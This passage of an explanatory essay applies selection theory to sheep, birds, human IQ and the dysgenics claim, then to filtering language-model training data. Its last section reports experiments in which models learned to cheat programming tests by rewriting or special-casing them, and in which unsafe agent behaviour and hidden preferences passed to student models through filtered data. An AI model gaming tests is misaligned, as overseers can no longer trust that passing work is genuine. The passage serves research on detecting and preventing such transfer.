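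Between 1990 and 2015, average breeding values rose by about 11 grams a year, with a 95 per cent range of 1 to 20 grams. The older family-tree method gave an estimate of 15 grams. Measured adult weight fell by 67 grams a year over the study, so other influences must have removed nearly 80 grams a year. Simulated random drift produced a larger genetic rise than the observed one in 2 to 6 per cent of comparisons, depending on the method. Hunter, Ashraf and colleagues conclude that selection is the more likely explanation but that they cannot exclude drift.

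The result is less secure for 2005 to 2015 alone. Over that period, the marker method still showed a small, non-significant rise, but the family-tree method showed a fall of 23 grams a year. The methods may disagree because the youngest sheep had few measured descendants, and the family-tree method relies more heavily on descendants' measurements.

Hidden evolution also explains only a little of the failed forecast. Ozgul and colleagues' figures imply a generation time of about three years, so a genetic gain of 11 grams a year is roughly 0.03 kg per generation. The breeder's equation predicted 0.57 kg, about 17 times as much. The two analyses used somewhat different sheep and years, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Even in a constant environment, most of the predicted gain would probably not have appeared, because much of the association between weight and breeding success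 was not genetic.

### How fast do wild populations evolve?

Biologists often compare rates of evolution across species in haldanes, where one haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation. Hunter, Ashraf and colleagues estimated the genetic change in sheep weight at about 0.049 haldanes, a rate that would move the average by one standard deviation in about 20 generations. Only about 11 per cent of more than 3,000 published rates for wild populations are higher.

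The comparison probably overstates the sheep's rate of change relative to the published rates. A gain of 0.03 kg per generation equals 0.049 haldanes only if one standard deviation is about 0.7 kg, and adult sheep's weights surely vary by more than that. The calculation used estimated breeding values, which vary less than measured weights, whereas most of the published rates come from measured traits.

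Some forecasts for wild populations have been more accurate. *Micro-evolutionary response of spring migration timing in a wild seabird* examines when common terns arrive in spring. The breeder's equation predicted a shift towards earlier arrival of 0.018 haldanes, and the estimated genetic change was broadly similar. Robertson's covariance predicted a shift of only 0.001 haldanes in the same direction, but its 95 per cent range ran from 0.084 haldanes earlier to 0.021 later. Because that range is so wide, the agreement between the two forecasts is weak evidence that the breeder's equation succeeded because its assumptions held.

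In *Gene flow drives periods of both evolutionary stasis and change*, Evans, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2026) tracked clutch size, the number of eggs in a nest, in neighbouring great tit populations before, during and after an experiment that altered their evolution. Year-to-year genetic changes went in the direction selection favoured but were smaller than the breeder's equation predicted. Much of the difference came from birds that arrived from elsewhere after selection had acted. For example, if selection raises the residents' genetic average by 0.3 eggs, and a third of the next breeders are newcomers at the old average, the population gains only 0.2. Forecasts that included immigration were much more accurate.

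Biologists can also estimate how quickly a population adapts as a whole, without choosing a trait. When the trait is fitness itself, Robertson's covariance is the additive genetic variance in relative fitness. If this variance is zero, no trait can evolve by selection, because animals with different genes have the same fitness on average. Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis (2022), in *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird*, estimated this variance from 28 years of records on about 6,000 common terns. Their estimates were effectively zero but very uncertain, even with so many birds.

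Evolution is easier to detect when conditions change drastically. *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field* (2026) lists populations that adapted to toxic metals, new predators, severe drought or herbicides within 5 to 20 generations. It is still unclear how fast populations adapt under more ordinary conditions. Most long-term animal studies were done under ordinary conditions, where the expected change per generation is small and a run of good or bad years can outweigh it.

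## Did the predicted decline in human intelligence occur?

Since the nineteenth century, some scientists have predicted that human intelligence will fall because less intelligent people have more children. Average intelligence test scores instead rose for most of the twentieth century. They have since fallen in some countries, but the best evidence on that fall, from Norway, suggests an environmental cause, not a genetic one. Genetic studies have found weak selection against variants associated with more education. How much this selection affects intelligence is uncertain, but even the higher estimates of the effect are only about a tenth the size of the earlier rise in scores.

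### The prediction and its political use

"Dysgenics" means a decline in traits that people consider desirable, caused by selection against them. In this debate the trait is nearly always intelligence. Galton, whose study of height helped lead to the breeder's equation, made an early forecast of such a decline in 1869. He had no intelligence tests and used social class as a stand-in. Fisher discussed the low fertility of the upper classes in his 1930 book on natural selection.

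In 1937 the psychologist Raymond Cattell forecast that average IQ in Britain would fall by about three points per generation. Test makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is usually 15. Richard Lynn, a psychologist who called himself a scientific racist, revived the argument in a 1996 book. Both reasoned that if low scorers have more children, and children inherit part of their parents' ability, the average must fall.

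Governments used this claim to justify coercion. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, many of them because officials had labelled them "feeble-minded". Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000. American eugenicists also campaigned against immigration. *Intelligence and Family Size* (Olneck and Wolfe, 1977) describes the eugenicists' alarm at high birth rates among immigrants they assumed to be less intelligent.

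### Putting numbers into the equation

A forecast needs a selection differential, S. Woodley of Menie, Figueredo and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the strength of genetic selection against heritable g*, who believe that a genetic decline is under way, calculate it with a formula from a 1927 paper by the psychologist Theodore Lentz. The formula weights each person's score by their number of children. This is the same covariance that Price later used for the selection term of his equation. It can also be written as

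S = r × 15 × (σ_w/w̄)

where r is the correlation between IQ and number of children, w̄ is the average number of children and σ_w is its standard deviation. In one of Olneck and Wolfe's samples, men had 2.83 children on average with a standard deviation of 1.42, so σ_w/w̄ is 0.5. A correlation of −0.1 would then give an S of −0.75 points. With a heritability of 0.5, average IQ should fall by about 0.4 points per generation.

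Woodley of Menie and colleagues list earlier American forecasts, including those by Robert Retherford and William Sewell, Daniel Vining, Lynn (once with Marian Van Court), and Charlie Reeve's team. The last column below shows each forecast divided by the heritability, or the parent–child resemblance, that the forecasters assumed.

| Forecast | Assumed heritability | Predicted change per generation | Implied S |
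|---|---|---|---|
| Retherford and Sewell, 1988 | 0.4 | −0.32 points | −0.8 |
| Vining, 1995 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Lynn, 1999 | 0.8 | −0.49 | −0.6 |
| Lynn and Van Court, 2004 | 0.71 | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| Reeve's team, 2013 | 0.5 | −0.83 | −1.7 |

These forecasts are much smaller than Cattell's three points per generation or the four points Lentz predicted. They also depend heavily on the assumed heritability. For example, Lynn's 1999 forecast is about the same as Vining's, although Vining's selection differential was over 60 per cent larger.

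Woodley of Menie and colleagues assumed a heritability of 0.86 for their own sample of 3,520 Americans and predicted a fall of 0.26 points per decade. They then added an estimate for harmful new mutations, which raised the predicted fall to 1.07 points per decade. More than three-quarters of the larger figure therefore comes from the mutation estimate rather than from selection on intelligence.

### What happened to test scores

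Cattell tested the forecast himself. He had measured the intelligence of ten-year-olds in the English city of Leicester in 1936, and in 1949 he tested a new group of ten-year-olds there. The average should have fallen by about one point, but it rose by about one.

In a much larger comparison in Scotland, researchers gave the same test to almost every 11-year-old in the country in 1932 and 1947, and the average score rose from about 34.5 to 36.7 out of 76. Some of the rise in both places may have come from children becoming more familiar with tests. Both comparisons also covered only about half a generation, so they were better evidence against a fall of three points per generation than against a fall of half a point.

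In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn showed that intelligence test scores had been rising in many countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (2021) cites two large meta-analyses that put this rise, now called the Flynn effect, at about three points per decade over the past century. According to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (2024), scores rose about twice as fast on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar problems as on tests of acquired knowledge. Researchers usually attribute the rise to better nutrition, medical care and schooling.

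The rise in intelligence test scores has slowed or stopped in some places and reversed in others. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries. Much of the evidence comes from tests of military conscripts in the Nordic countries, which *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (2026) reviews. Finnish scores rose from 1988 to 1997 and then fell. The researchers who reported this, including Lynn, suggested dysgenic fertility as a possible cause. In Norway, arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to fall sharply in the mid-1990s.

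Selection would be an unlikely explanation for such a sudden reversal. If it lowered scores by 0.1 to 0.3 points per decade, it could not by itself have turned a rise of three points per decade into a fall. Proponents reply that environmental gains had hidden the decline caused by selection until those gains stopped. In that case, scores should fall by no more than 0.1 to 0.3 points per decade.

### Comparing Norwegian brothers

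In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) tested the genetic explanation with the conscription scores of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Full brothers have the same two parents, so a younger brother's genes should on average be no better or worse than an older brother's. If scores fall because low-scoring families have more children, the decline should appear between families but not between brothers.

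Suppose scores are falling by two points per decade, and brothers are born five years apart. If the cause is a change in schools that affects every family, younger brothers should score one point lower than older ones, beyond the usual effect of birth order. If the cause is a growing share of children from low-scoring families, brothers should differ only by the birth-order effect.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) report in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* that average scores among first-born sons rose until the 1975 birth year and then fell. Their first analysis of brothers also showed a rise and then a fall within families, but the fall was much smaller than the one between families. By itself, that difference would be consistent with a genetic contribution to the decline.

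The second analysis used families whose first two children were boys. It corrected for regression to the mean, since the brother of a very high scorer usually scores lower, and allowed the effect of birth order to change over time. It also corrected for missing scores, because in later years more men had no score and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers. After these corrections, the trend within families matched the trend between families.

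The main result holds without the corrections, although the full match depends on them. Even the first analysis found a fall in scores between brothers, which a change in the mix of families cannot produce. Bratsberg and Rogeberg conclude that any genetic effect was negligible over the period, but they did not identify the environmental cause.

The tests themselves may also explain part of the fall. The Nordic review cites one study that attributes the fall to outdated vocabulary items and reliance on digital tools for arithmetic, and another that points to changes in what the Norwegian test measures. If so, young men may have become worse at these tests without becoming less intelligent. Likewise, the earlier rise in scores may not reflect a rise in intelligence.

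### Did forecasters measure selection correctly?

Many early researchers tested schoolchildren's intelligence and asked how many brothers and sisters they had. Children from large families scored lower, which researchers took as evidence that less intelligent adults had more children. But these studies left out adults without children, and that omission can substantially change the result.

| | Lower-scoring adults | Higher-scoring adults |
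|---|---|---|
| Average IQ | 90 | 110 |
| Number of adults | 100 | 100 |
| Share who have children | 60% | 90% |
| Children per parent | 3 | 2 |
| Total children | 180 | 180 |

The two groups produce the same number of children, so S is zero. Yet children of lower-scoring parents have two siblings each, while the others have one. A researcher who looked only at parents would find that they average 102 when each parent counts once and 100 when each counts once per child. From this apparent S of −2 points and a heritability of 0.5, the researcher would forecast that IQ will fall by one point per generation, although selection has no effect on IQ in this population.

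James Higgins, Elizabeth Reed and Sheldon Reed made this correction in 1962 by looking at fertility from the parents' side and including people who had no children. Kolk and Barclay report in *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* that almost no relation between IQ and fertility remained. Beginning in 1963, Carl Bajema studied people from Kalamazoo, Michigan, and found that higher scorers had slightly more children. These results seemed to solve what psychologists called the Cattell paradox, that scores had not fallen even though less intelligent people appeared to have larger families.

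In two samples of American men, Olneck and Wolfe found that higher scorers came from smaller families, with correlations of −0.28 and −0.10 between score and number of siblings. But the same men's scores had a correlation of +0.06 with their own number of children. The samples included only men who had married, so the omission of unmarried men cannot explain the difference. Olneck and Wolfe suggest that some earlier studies had also counted children too soon. People with lower scores tend to start families younger, so they have more children at 25 even if the numbers are equal by 45.

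The relation remains in some groups after the correction. These early studies covered a few American groups, mostly born before 1930, who raised children during the baby boom. Retherford and Sewell, in *How Intelligence Affects Fertility*, studied people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957 and found that those with higher IQs had slightly fewer children. The difference was considerably larger among women. Most later American studies, whose counts are better than those of the 1920s, also imply a small negative S.

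In Sweden, men with higher intelligence test scores had more children, the opposite of the pattern expected to cause a decline. Kolk and Barclay linked the test scores of 779,146 Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967 to their children's birth records. When they compared brothers, men in the lowest score category had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, while men in the highest had 0.14 more.

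Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, calculated a selection differential of about +0.5 IQ points per generation for 572,029 Norwegian men and their 1.1 million children. As in the invented population, low scorers were the most likely to have no children, but those with at least two were more likely to have another than other fathers with at least two. The differential remained stable through large changes in education, contraception and women's employment.

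Nobody can calculate the overall S for Norway from these figures, because few women took the conscription test. Mothers and fathers contribute equally, so an S of −0.5 for women would cancel the men's +0.5. Such a value is plausible, although the evidence concerns education, which is only a rough stand-in for intelligence. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) finds that selection on education worked in opposite directions in men and women, and cites similar results from registers in four Nordic countries.

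Leaving out childless adults therefore helps explain why the declines forecast in the 1920s and 1930s were so large. It is a weaker objection to modern American forecasts of a decline of less than one IQ point per generation.

### How much of the difference do children inherit?

Critics also argue that forecasters overstated heritability. The figure of 0.86 that Woodley of Menie and colleagues used comes from a twin study and applies to a common factor behind several tests, which contains less measurement error than any single score. The breeder's equation instead requires the slope of children's scores on their parents' scores.

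Kolk and Barclay put the usual correlation between one parent's score and a child's at 0.3 to 0.4. According to Higgins and the Reeds, husbands' and wives' scores had a correlation of about 0.33. If we take 0.35 for each parent, the slope on the average of both parents is

b = 2 × 0.35/(1 + 0.33) = 0.53

With this slope, an S of −1 lowers the next generation's scores by about half a point, compared with 0.86 points under the higher heritability. The correction makes the predicted decline smaller but cannot reverse it.

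Some of the resemblance between parents and children comes from upbringing. Parents who read a lot pass on their genes and also fill the house with books, so an estimate of inheritance based on comparing parents with children includes both effects. As with the well-fed animals that also fed their young well, the prediction holds only while parents continue to pass on the advantages of their environment. Better schools could make up for a poor start at home, and the prediction would then fail even though genes mattered as much as before.

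The same problem affects polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants on a trait. Researchers estimate each variant's effect from large samples of mostly unrelated people. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) warn that these estimates can be too high. Children may inherit a variant that made their mother stay longer at school, and they also benefit from her education. People also tend to have children with partners of similar education, which brings favourable variants together.

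Comparing siblings removes most of this inflation, because siblings share their parents and their home, and chance decides which variants each one inherits. If a polygenic score predicts half as large a difference in IQ between siblings as between unrelated people, researchers should also halve the genetic decline in IQ they infer from it. The variants may still be becoming rarer at the measured rate, because the inflation affects only the estimate of how much the variants affect IQ.

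### Is a genetic decline hidden by better conditions?

Defenders of the dysgenic forecast now mostly argue that genes for intelligence have become less common, but that better conditions have raised scores by more than this genetic change has lowered them. Biologists proposed a similar explanation for the collared flycatchers, but with the directions reversed. Defenders of the forecast most often cite evidence from Iceland.

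Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated polygenic scores for education and compared them with family records for 109,120 Icelanders. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men. They used these figures to calculate how fast the average score should fall.

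1. Women had 2.84 children on average and contribute half of the next generation's genes. Their contribution is (−0.084/2)/2.84 = −0.015 standard deviations per generation.
2. The same calculation for men, who had 2.73 children on average, gives −0.010.
3. Mothers were about 27.5 years old on average when their children were born, and fathers about 30. Together the two contributions come to about −0.009 standard deviations per decade.
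4. People with high scores also have children later, so they contribute fewer generations per century. Including this raises the fall to about 0.010 per decade.

The calculation is a form of Robertson's covariance, with the polygenic score in place of the breeding value. It agrees with a more direct measurement. Among Icelanders born from 1940 onwards, the average score fell by 0.012 standard deviations per decade, which is within the margin of error. Kong and colleagues gave less weight to the trend among people born earlier, because those with high scores live longer and so were more likely to survive until the study collected samples.

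In a group of 1,577 Icelanders who had taken an IQ test, each additional standard deviation of the polygenic score was associated with 3.8 more IQ points. A fall of 0.010 standard deviations per decade therefore corresponds to a fall of 0.038 IQ points per decade. At that rate, average IQ would fall by one point in about 260 years.

But the score captures only 3.74 per cent of the variance in education. Kong and colleagues therefore estimated what would happen if genes accounted for 30 per cent and the unmeasured variants behaved like the measured ones. The full genetic component would then fall √(30/3.74) = 2.8 times as fast, and each standard deviation of it would have 2.8 times the effect on IQ. Together, these make the estimated decline in IQ eight times as large, or 0.30 points per decade.

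They tested part of this reasoning with a weaker score, which captured 2.52 per cent of the variance rather than 3.74 per cent. The estimated decline was 1.22 times as large with the stronger score as with the weaker one, as the square-root rule predicts. This supports the rule over a short range, but the step from 3.74 to 30 per cent is much larger.

The extrapolation to IQ also implies that each standard deviation of the full component raises IQ by 2.8 × 3.8 = 10.8 points. The component would then account for about half of the variance in IQ, even though it accounts for only 30 per cent of the variance in education, the trait for which researchers built the score. This is possible only if the unmeasured variants are linked to IQ as strongly as the measured ones are. If the measured association is partly due to upbringing, the extrapolation also multiplies that error by eight.

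Kong and colleagues suggest that the score also reflects long-term planning and the ability to delay gratification, and selection may act mainly on these traits. When they excluded children born to women under 22 and men under 23, the relation between score and number of children disappeared, so early parenthood explains that relation. If the variants that lead people to postpone having children are only weakly related to reasoning ability, IQ would fall more slowly than the extrapolation predicts.

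Norway's positive S for men does not rule out selection against some of the variants associated with intelligence, because selection on a measured trait can differ from selection on the genes for it. In Iceland, men with more education had about as many children as other men, but those with higher polygenic scores had fewer. In the wild sheep, selection was strong on measured weight but almost absent on the genes for it.

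### Evidence from Britain and the United States

In a 2016 study of Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953, Jonathan Beauchamp also found selection against genetic variants associated with more education. He estimated the effect at about 1.5 months less schooling per generation, which is small compared with the increase in schooling over the same period. He warned against projecting the result over more than one generation.

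Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui examined 33 polygenic scores in UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers. People whose scores predicted more education and higher earnings tended to have fewer children. Correcting for differences between the volunteers and the general population increased the estimated effects by 48 per cent on average, but the effects remained small.

The pattern was much stronger among people with low incomes and people who were not living with a partner. It reversed among women who became mothers later. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this with an economic theory. People who earn more can more easily afford children, but they also lose more income when they take time away from work. Which effect is stronger depends on income, childcare and family life, so selection could weaken or reverse as these change. Anyone who multiplies today's estimate by ten generations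 assumes that these conditions will stay the same.

Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, give one of the few direct estimates for cognitive ability. In 8,827 white Americans, they estimated that selection lowers the genetic average by 0.055 standard deviations per generation, after scaling up the measured effect to allow for errors in the polygenic score. With a heritability of 0.51, this gives

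−0.055 × √0.51 × 15 = −0.59 IQ points per generation

They call this figure a guess. After correction for the number of tests, only five of the 68 scores they tested were statistically significantly related to fertility. These included the score for education but not the one for cognitive performance. The data also suggest that selection acted in a similar direction across three generations, so its effects could have accumulated.

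The estimates differ in method and population, but they can be put on one scale.

| Source | Change in IQ points per decade |
|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, measured variants only | −0.04 |
| Kong and colleagues, extrapolated to all variants | −0.30 |
| Hugh-Jones and Edwards, assuming 30 years per generation | −0.20 |
| Woodley of Menie and colleagues, selection only | −0.26 |
| Flynn effect | about +3 |

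Each of the three larger estimates depends on scaling up a weaker measurement or on a high heritability, so their apparent agreement gives them only limited support. The smallest estimate is the only one based on measured variants alone.

### Has general intelligence already fallen?

Woodley of Menie and colleagues argue that the Flynn effect hides a decline that can be seen in other evidence. They distinguish general intelligence, the common factor behind performance on different tests, from more specialised skills. In their view, better conditions have raised specialised skills while selection has lowered general intelligence.

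Some evidence suggests that scores have risen unevenly. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores rose in Austria between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different tests weakened. Test-takers may have become more specialised. But weaker correlations do not mean that ability has fallen, since people can improve at every task while their strengths become more varied.

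Woodley of Menie and colleagues cite slower reaction times as evidence of an actual fall, and infer from them a loss of 0.57 to 1.21 points per decade. Reaction time is only loosely related to intelligence, and comparisons across a century involve different instruments and groups of people. The inferred loss is also at least twice the 0.26 points they estimate for selection, and agrees with their forecast only after they add the figure for mutations.

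They also tested whether selection acts mainly on general intelligence. If it does, scores on the tests that best reflect general intelligence should have the most negative relation to number of children. The correlation was in the expected direction but weak, at 0.17. Even a strong correlation would have been evidence only about which abilities selection acts on, not about whether any of them had declined.

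### What rising scores can refute

The formula R = bS + c includes a shift, c, that affects all children alike. Cattell and other early forecasters treated c as zero or close to it, so they expected scores to fall. Scores instead rose by about three points per decade, which made the forecast wrong regardless of any genetic change.

The claim about genes concerns only part of bS. A change of +3.0 points per decade could be an environmental gain of 3.0 with no genetic effect, or an environmental gain of 3.3 with a genetic loss of 0.3. Test scores alone cannot separate these, so the recent falls are not evidence of genetic decline unless something rules out an environmental cause. In Norway, the comparison of brothers supports an environmental cause.

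The Flynn effect does not contradict the forecast if the forecast is about genes rather than test scores, but the predicted decline is then much less alarming. At 0.3 points per decade, selection would take a century to offset the gain from one decade of the Flynn effect.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

The three explanations can all be partly true, but each predicts something that researchers could check.

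| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Forecasters mismeasured selection | Complete records of both sexes, including people without children, show little or no relation between IQ and number of children |
| Children inherit less than forecasters assumed | Low scorers do have more children, but genetic effects estimated from siblings imply almost no fall in IQ |
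| Better conditions hide a genetic decline | Genetic effects estimated from siblings imply a steady fall in IQ across birth years, and scores rise faster within families than in the population as a whole |

The most useful missing evidence on selection is a set of women's test scores as complete as the Scandinavian records for men. To test the other two explanations, researchers would need polygenic scores for cognitive ability based on differences between siblings, measured in people born over many decades and corrected for survival. A falling average score would support a hidden decline, though researchers would also have to rule out migration and random drift.

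More studies of brothers and sisters could help too. Over 30 years, a genetic loss of 0.3 points per decade would produce a gap of 0.9 points between the trend within families and the trend between them. Norwegian samples are large enough to detect a gap of that size, because each birth year contains roughly 25,000 to 33,000 men and the random error in a year's average is only about a tenth of a point. But the gap in the first Norwegian analysis closed only after corrections for birth order, missing scores and regression to the mean, and a modest error in those corrections could hide or create a difference of 0.9 points. The loss calculated from Iceland's measured variants alone would produce a gap of only about 0.1 points, which is too small for this method to detect reliably.

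## When should a predicted decline in a model's trait appear, and when should it not?

A decline in a trait should appear when answers to the same prompt still differ in how much they show the trait, the filter keeps those that show less of it, and each round of training continues from the previous model. The measurements before and after training also need to use the same test prompts, system prompt and sampling settings. If training continues until the model fits the kept answers, the next model should show the trait about as often as those answers do.

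The one run in *value dynamics* where a program always picked the least risky answers came close to this case, and the model's taste for gambling fell. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied cheating on programming tests. Its models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could cheat by rewriting the test that checked the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model, wrote about 16,000 example solutions and sometimes cheated when it could not find a real solution.

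When Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheating example before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero throughout later reinforcement learning, and the model ended up solving about 78 per cent of problems honestly. When they kept every example that passed the test, 1.2 per cent of the kept examples were cheats, and reinforcement learning then raised cheating to between 80 and 90 per cent in two models. Neither model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can keep a trait from spreading, but it is weaker evidence that a filter can reduce a trait the model already has.

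### Reasons a decline may not appear

If the predicted decline does not appear, a developer can inspect the pool and the kept set, and can train a control on the same number of answers kept at random. This control is the random-filter run in the table.

| Reason | What the developer would see |
|---|---|
| S comes from the wrong pool | S shrinks or vanishes when the developer recalculates it on everything the model wrote under normal conditions |
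| The filter only favours some prompts over others | S is negative overall but near zero within each prompt |
| Each round restarts from the original model | S stays negative while the trait levels off, and a random-filter run moves back towards the original model |
| The spread has run out | Answers to the same prompt score almost alike, S is near zero, and adding more varied answers makes the trait move again |
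| The judge's preferences shift | The correlation between the judge's score and the trait weakens or changes sign from one round to the next |
| A linked trait pulls the other way | The trait falls less than S predicts even after subtracting the random-filter run, and the linked trait changes too |
| Other parts of training raise the trait | The trait also rises in the random-filter run |

When a filter has several stages, it is easy to measure S against the wrong pool. Suppose a model cheats in 200 of 1,000 answers. All the cheating answers pass the tests, but only half of the 800 honest ones do, so a third of the 600 passing answers cheat. A second filter removes half of the cheating answers, which leaves 100 among 500, or 20 per cent. S is −13 points if measured against the answers that passed the tests. But the model cheated in 20 per cent of everything it wrote, so S measured against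 that full pool is zero, and the next model should cheat as often as before. Early researchers on human fertility made a similar mistake when they left out adults without children.

A trait can level off because of restarts or because the model's outputs no longer vary in that trait, but the selection differential S falls to zero only in the second case. In *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, restarts limited the growth of traits under preference training, and they can limit a decline in the same way.

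When a judge's preferences seem to shift, the developer can have it rescore saved answers from the first round. If the scores match the originals, the judge has not changed, and the shift must come from the new answers. Different scores mean the judge has changed, which can happen when the judge is the model in training. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge would avoid this.

A forecast can also hold after fine-tuning and then fail after later training. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of which 1.2 per cent were cheats, and the models still almost never cheated, as the rule R = S would predict. When reinforcement learning then rewarded any answer that passed the test, cheating spread. In another experiment, they kept the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5, 10 or 20 per cent of them cheats. In all three small models tested, cheating took off latest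 with 5 per cent. Cheating did not spread in every model, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after fine-tuning on the 1.2 per cent mixture. A developer who tested the models only after fine-tuning could not have told which ones would later cheat.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also learn a trait from examples that show no visible sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

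1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and the teacher then continues sequences of random numbers.
2. A filter drops every output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers fine-tune a student, a copy of the same original model, on the remaining numbers. They leave out the prompt about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than the original model does.

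Vo and colleagues report that the filter removed 23 to 38 per cent of the number sequences and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B it appeared for only a few animals. It occurred only when the teacher and student shared a base model or had closely matched behaviour.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared base model would matter. Let d be the difference between the teacher's parameters and the original model's, and let a be the list of slopes that relate the next number in a sequence to each parameter. The teacher's prediction for that number differs from the original model's by about a · d. A student that starts from the original model and takes a small step towards the teacher's prediction changes its parameters by η(a · d)a, where η is the step size. Multiplying this change by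 d shows how far it goes in the teacher's direction:

d · η(a · d)a = η(a · d)²

A square cannot be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject either moves the student towards the teacher in that direction or leaves the distance unchanged. If the student starts from a different model, the slopes differ and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version, but only for one small step of imitation. Real students take many steps and learn from filtered text, so the proof makes transfer plausible but does not guarantee it.

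In the Price equation, the failure is in the transmission term, E(w Δz)/w̄, where Δz for a model is the trait in the new model minus the trait in the examples it learned from. The selection term is correct, because the filter removed every visible mention of the animal. But Vo and colleagues' first-generation students, which trained only on numbers, still mentioned owls in 55.6 per cent of their answers. Δz is therefore about +56 points, whereas the one-round rule R = S sets it to zero.

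A random-filter run would show only that the filter had made little difference, not where such a trait came from, because the same teacher wrote the numbers. Vo and colleagues added a second kind of control, in which a teacher with no special preference wrote the numbers and everything else stayed the same. Students trained on these numbers showed essentially no shift towards owls in their internal activity, so training on numbers does not produce the preference by itself.

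### When does hidden transfer happen?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends heavily on how developers train the student. LoRA, a common training method, leaves a model's own parameters fixed and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on its rank. The original Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 20.8 per cent at rank 8, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. Fine-tuning all the parameters removed the effect. At ranks 1 and 2, mentions of wolves fell to about 1 per cent, so the transmission term can also be negative.

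The system prompt mattered just as much. The rank-32 model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9 per cent without it. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a stable way of passing on traits. That may be true of the open models they tested. But the most reliable results came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether LoRA explains those results too.

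The need for a shared base model is also less strict than it first appeared. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was a different model, such as GPT, and removed every mention of that name from the training data. After training on 100,000 examples, a student from Google's Gemma family still ranked GPT first when asked about its identity. Animal and plant preferences passed between families more weakly, but the effect grew with more data. The researchers compared each student with one trained on data from an unaltered Qwen teacher, because ordinary Qwen data already changed Gemma's behaviour.

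*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that student models picked up unsafe behaviour from a biased teacher, even though copying the actions in their training data should have made them more cautious. The experiments used agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. A filter removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the biased teacher's outputs, and the actions in the remaining outputs had less serious consequences than an ordinary model's actions. Unsafe behaviour still passed to the students, including larger ones for which the filter had kept most of the data. Students of the control teachers, whose outputs had the same style, stayed near their normal behaviour in tasks with several turns.

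Filtering can stop the transfer by leaving too little data. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in random seed, and all eight mentioned owls whenever they were asked to choose an animal. But the share of their outputs that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. Teachers that mostly answered in words had few outputs left, and one of them did not transfer its preference because the number of examples mattered more than their visible content.

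Testing for a single trait can miss part of the transfer, because students can pick up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one, as with the shades of red in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*. For example, a developer who tests only for a fondness for owls might miss a new fondness for eagles.

### Cheating learned from honest answers

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), describes an experiment in which the model still learned to cheat after the filter removed all the cheating. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test, which a correct program would fail. The model could pass every test only by writing a special exception for the incorrect one, which counted as cheating.

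The researchers used a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if that required special exceptions. With this prompt, the model cheated in 28 per cent of its answers. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and discarded any remaining cheats, which left 146 honest answers. Another model labelled the answers, and ariana_azarbal also checked many by hand and removed two or three cheats that the labelling had missed. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers without the system prompt.

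On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated more often than the original. A model trained on the same answers, but with the leading prompt left in place, cheated less often than the original. The researchers also trained models only on cheating answers.

| Answers used for training | Leading prompt left in | Leading prompt removed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest only | Less cheating than in the original model | More cheating than in the original model |
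| Cheating only | Slightly more than with honest answers and the prompt removed | The most cheating |

The two runs in the top row used the same kept answers, so the selection term S was the same in both, at −28 points measured against the pool. The runs differed only in the prompt used during training, so the difference in outcome must come from the transmission term. The new model learned the answers in a different environment from the one that produced them, like plants that grow in a drier field than their parents did.

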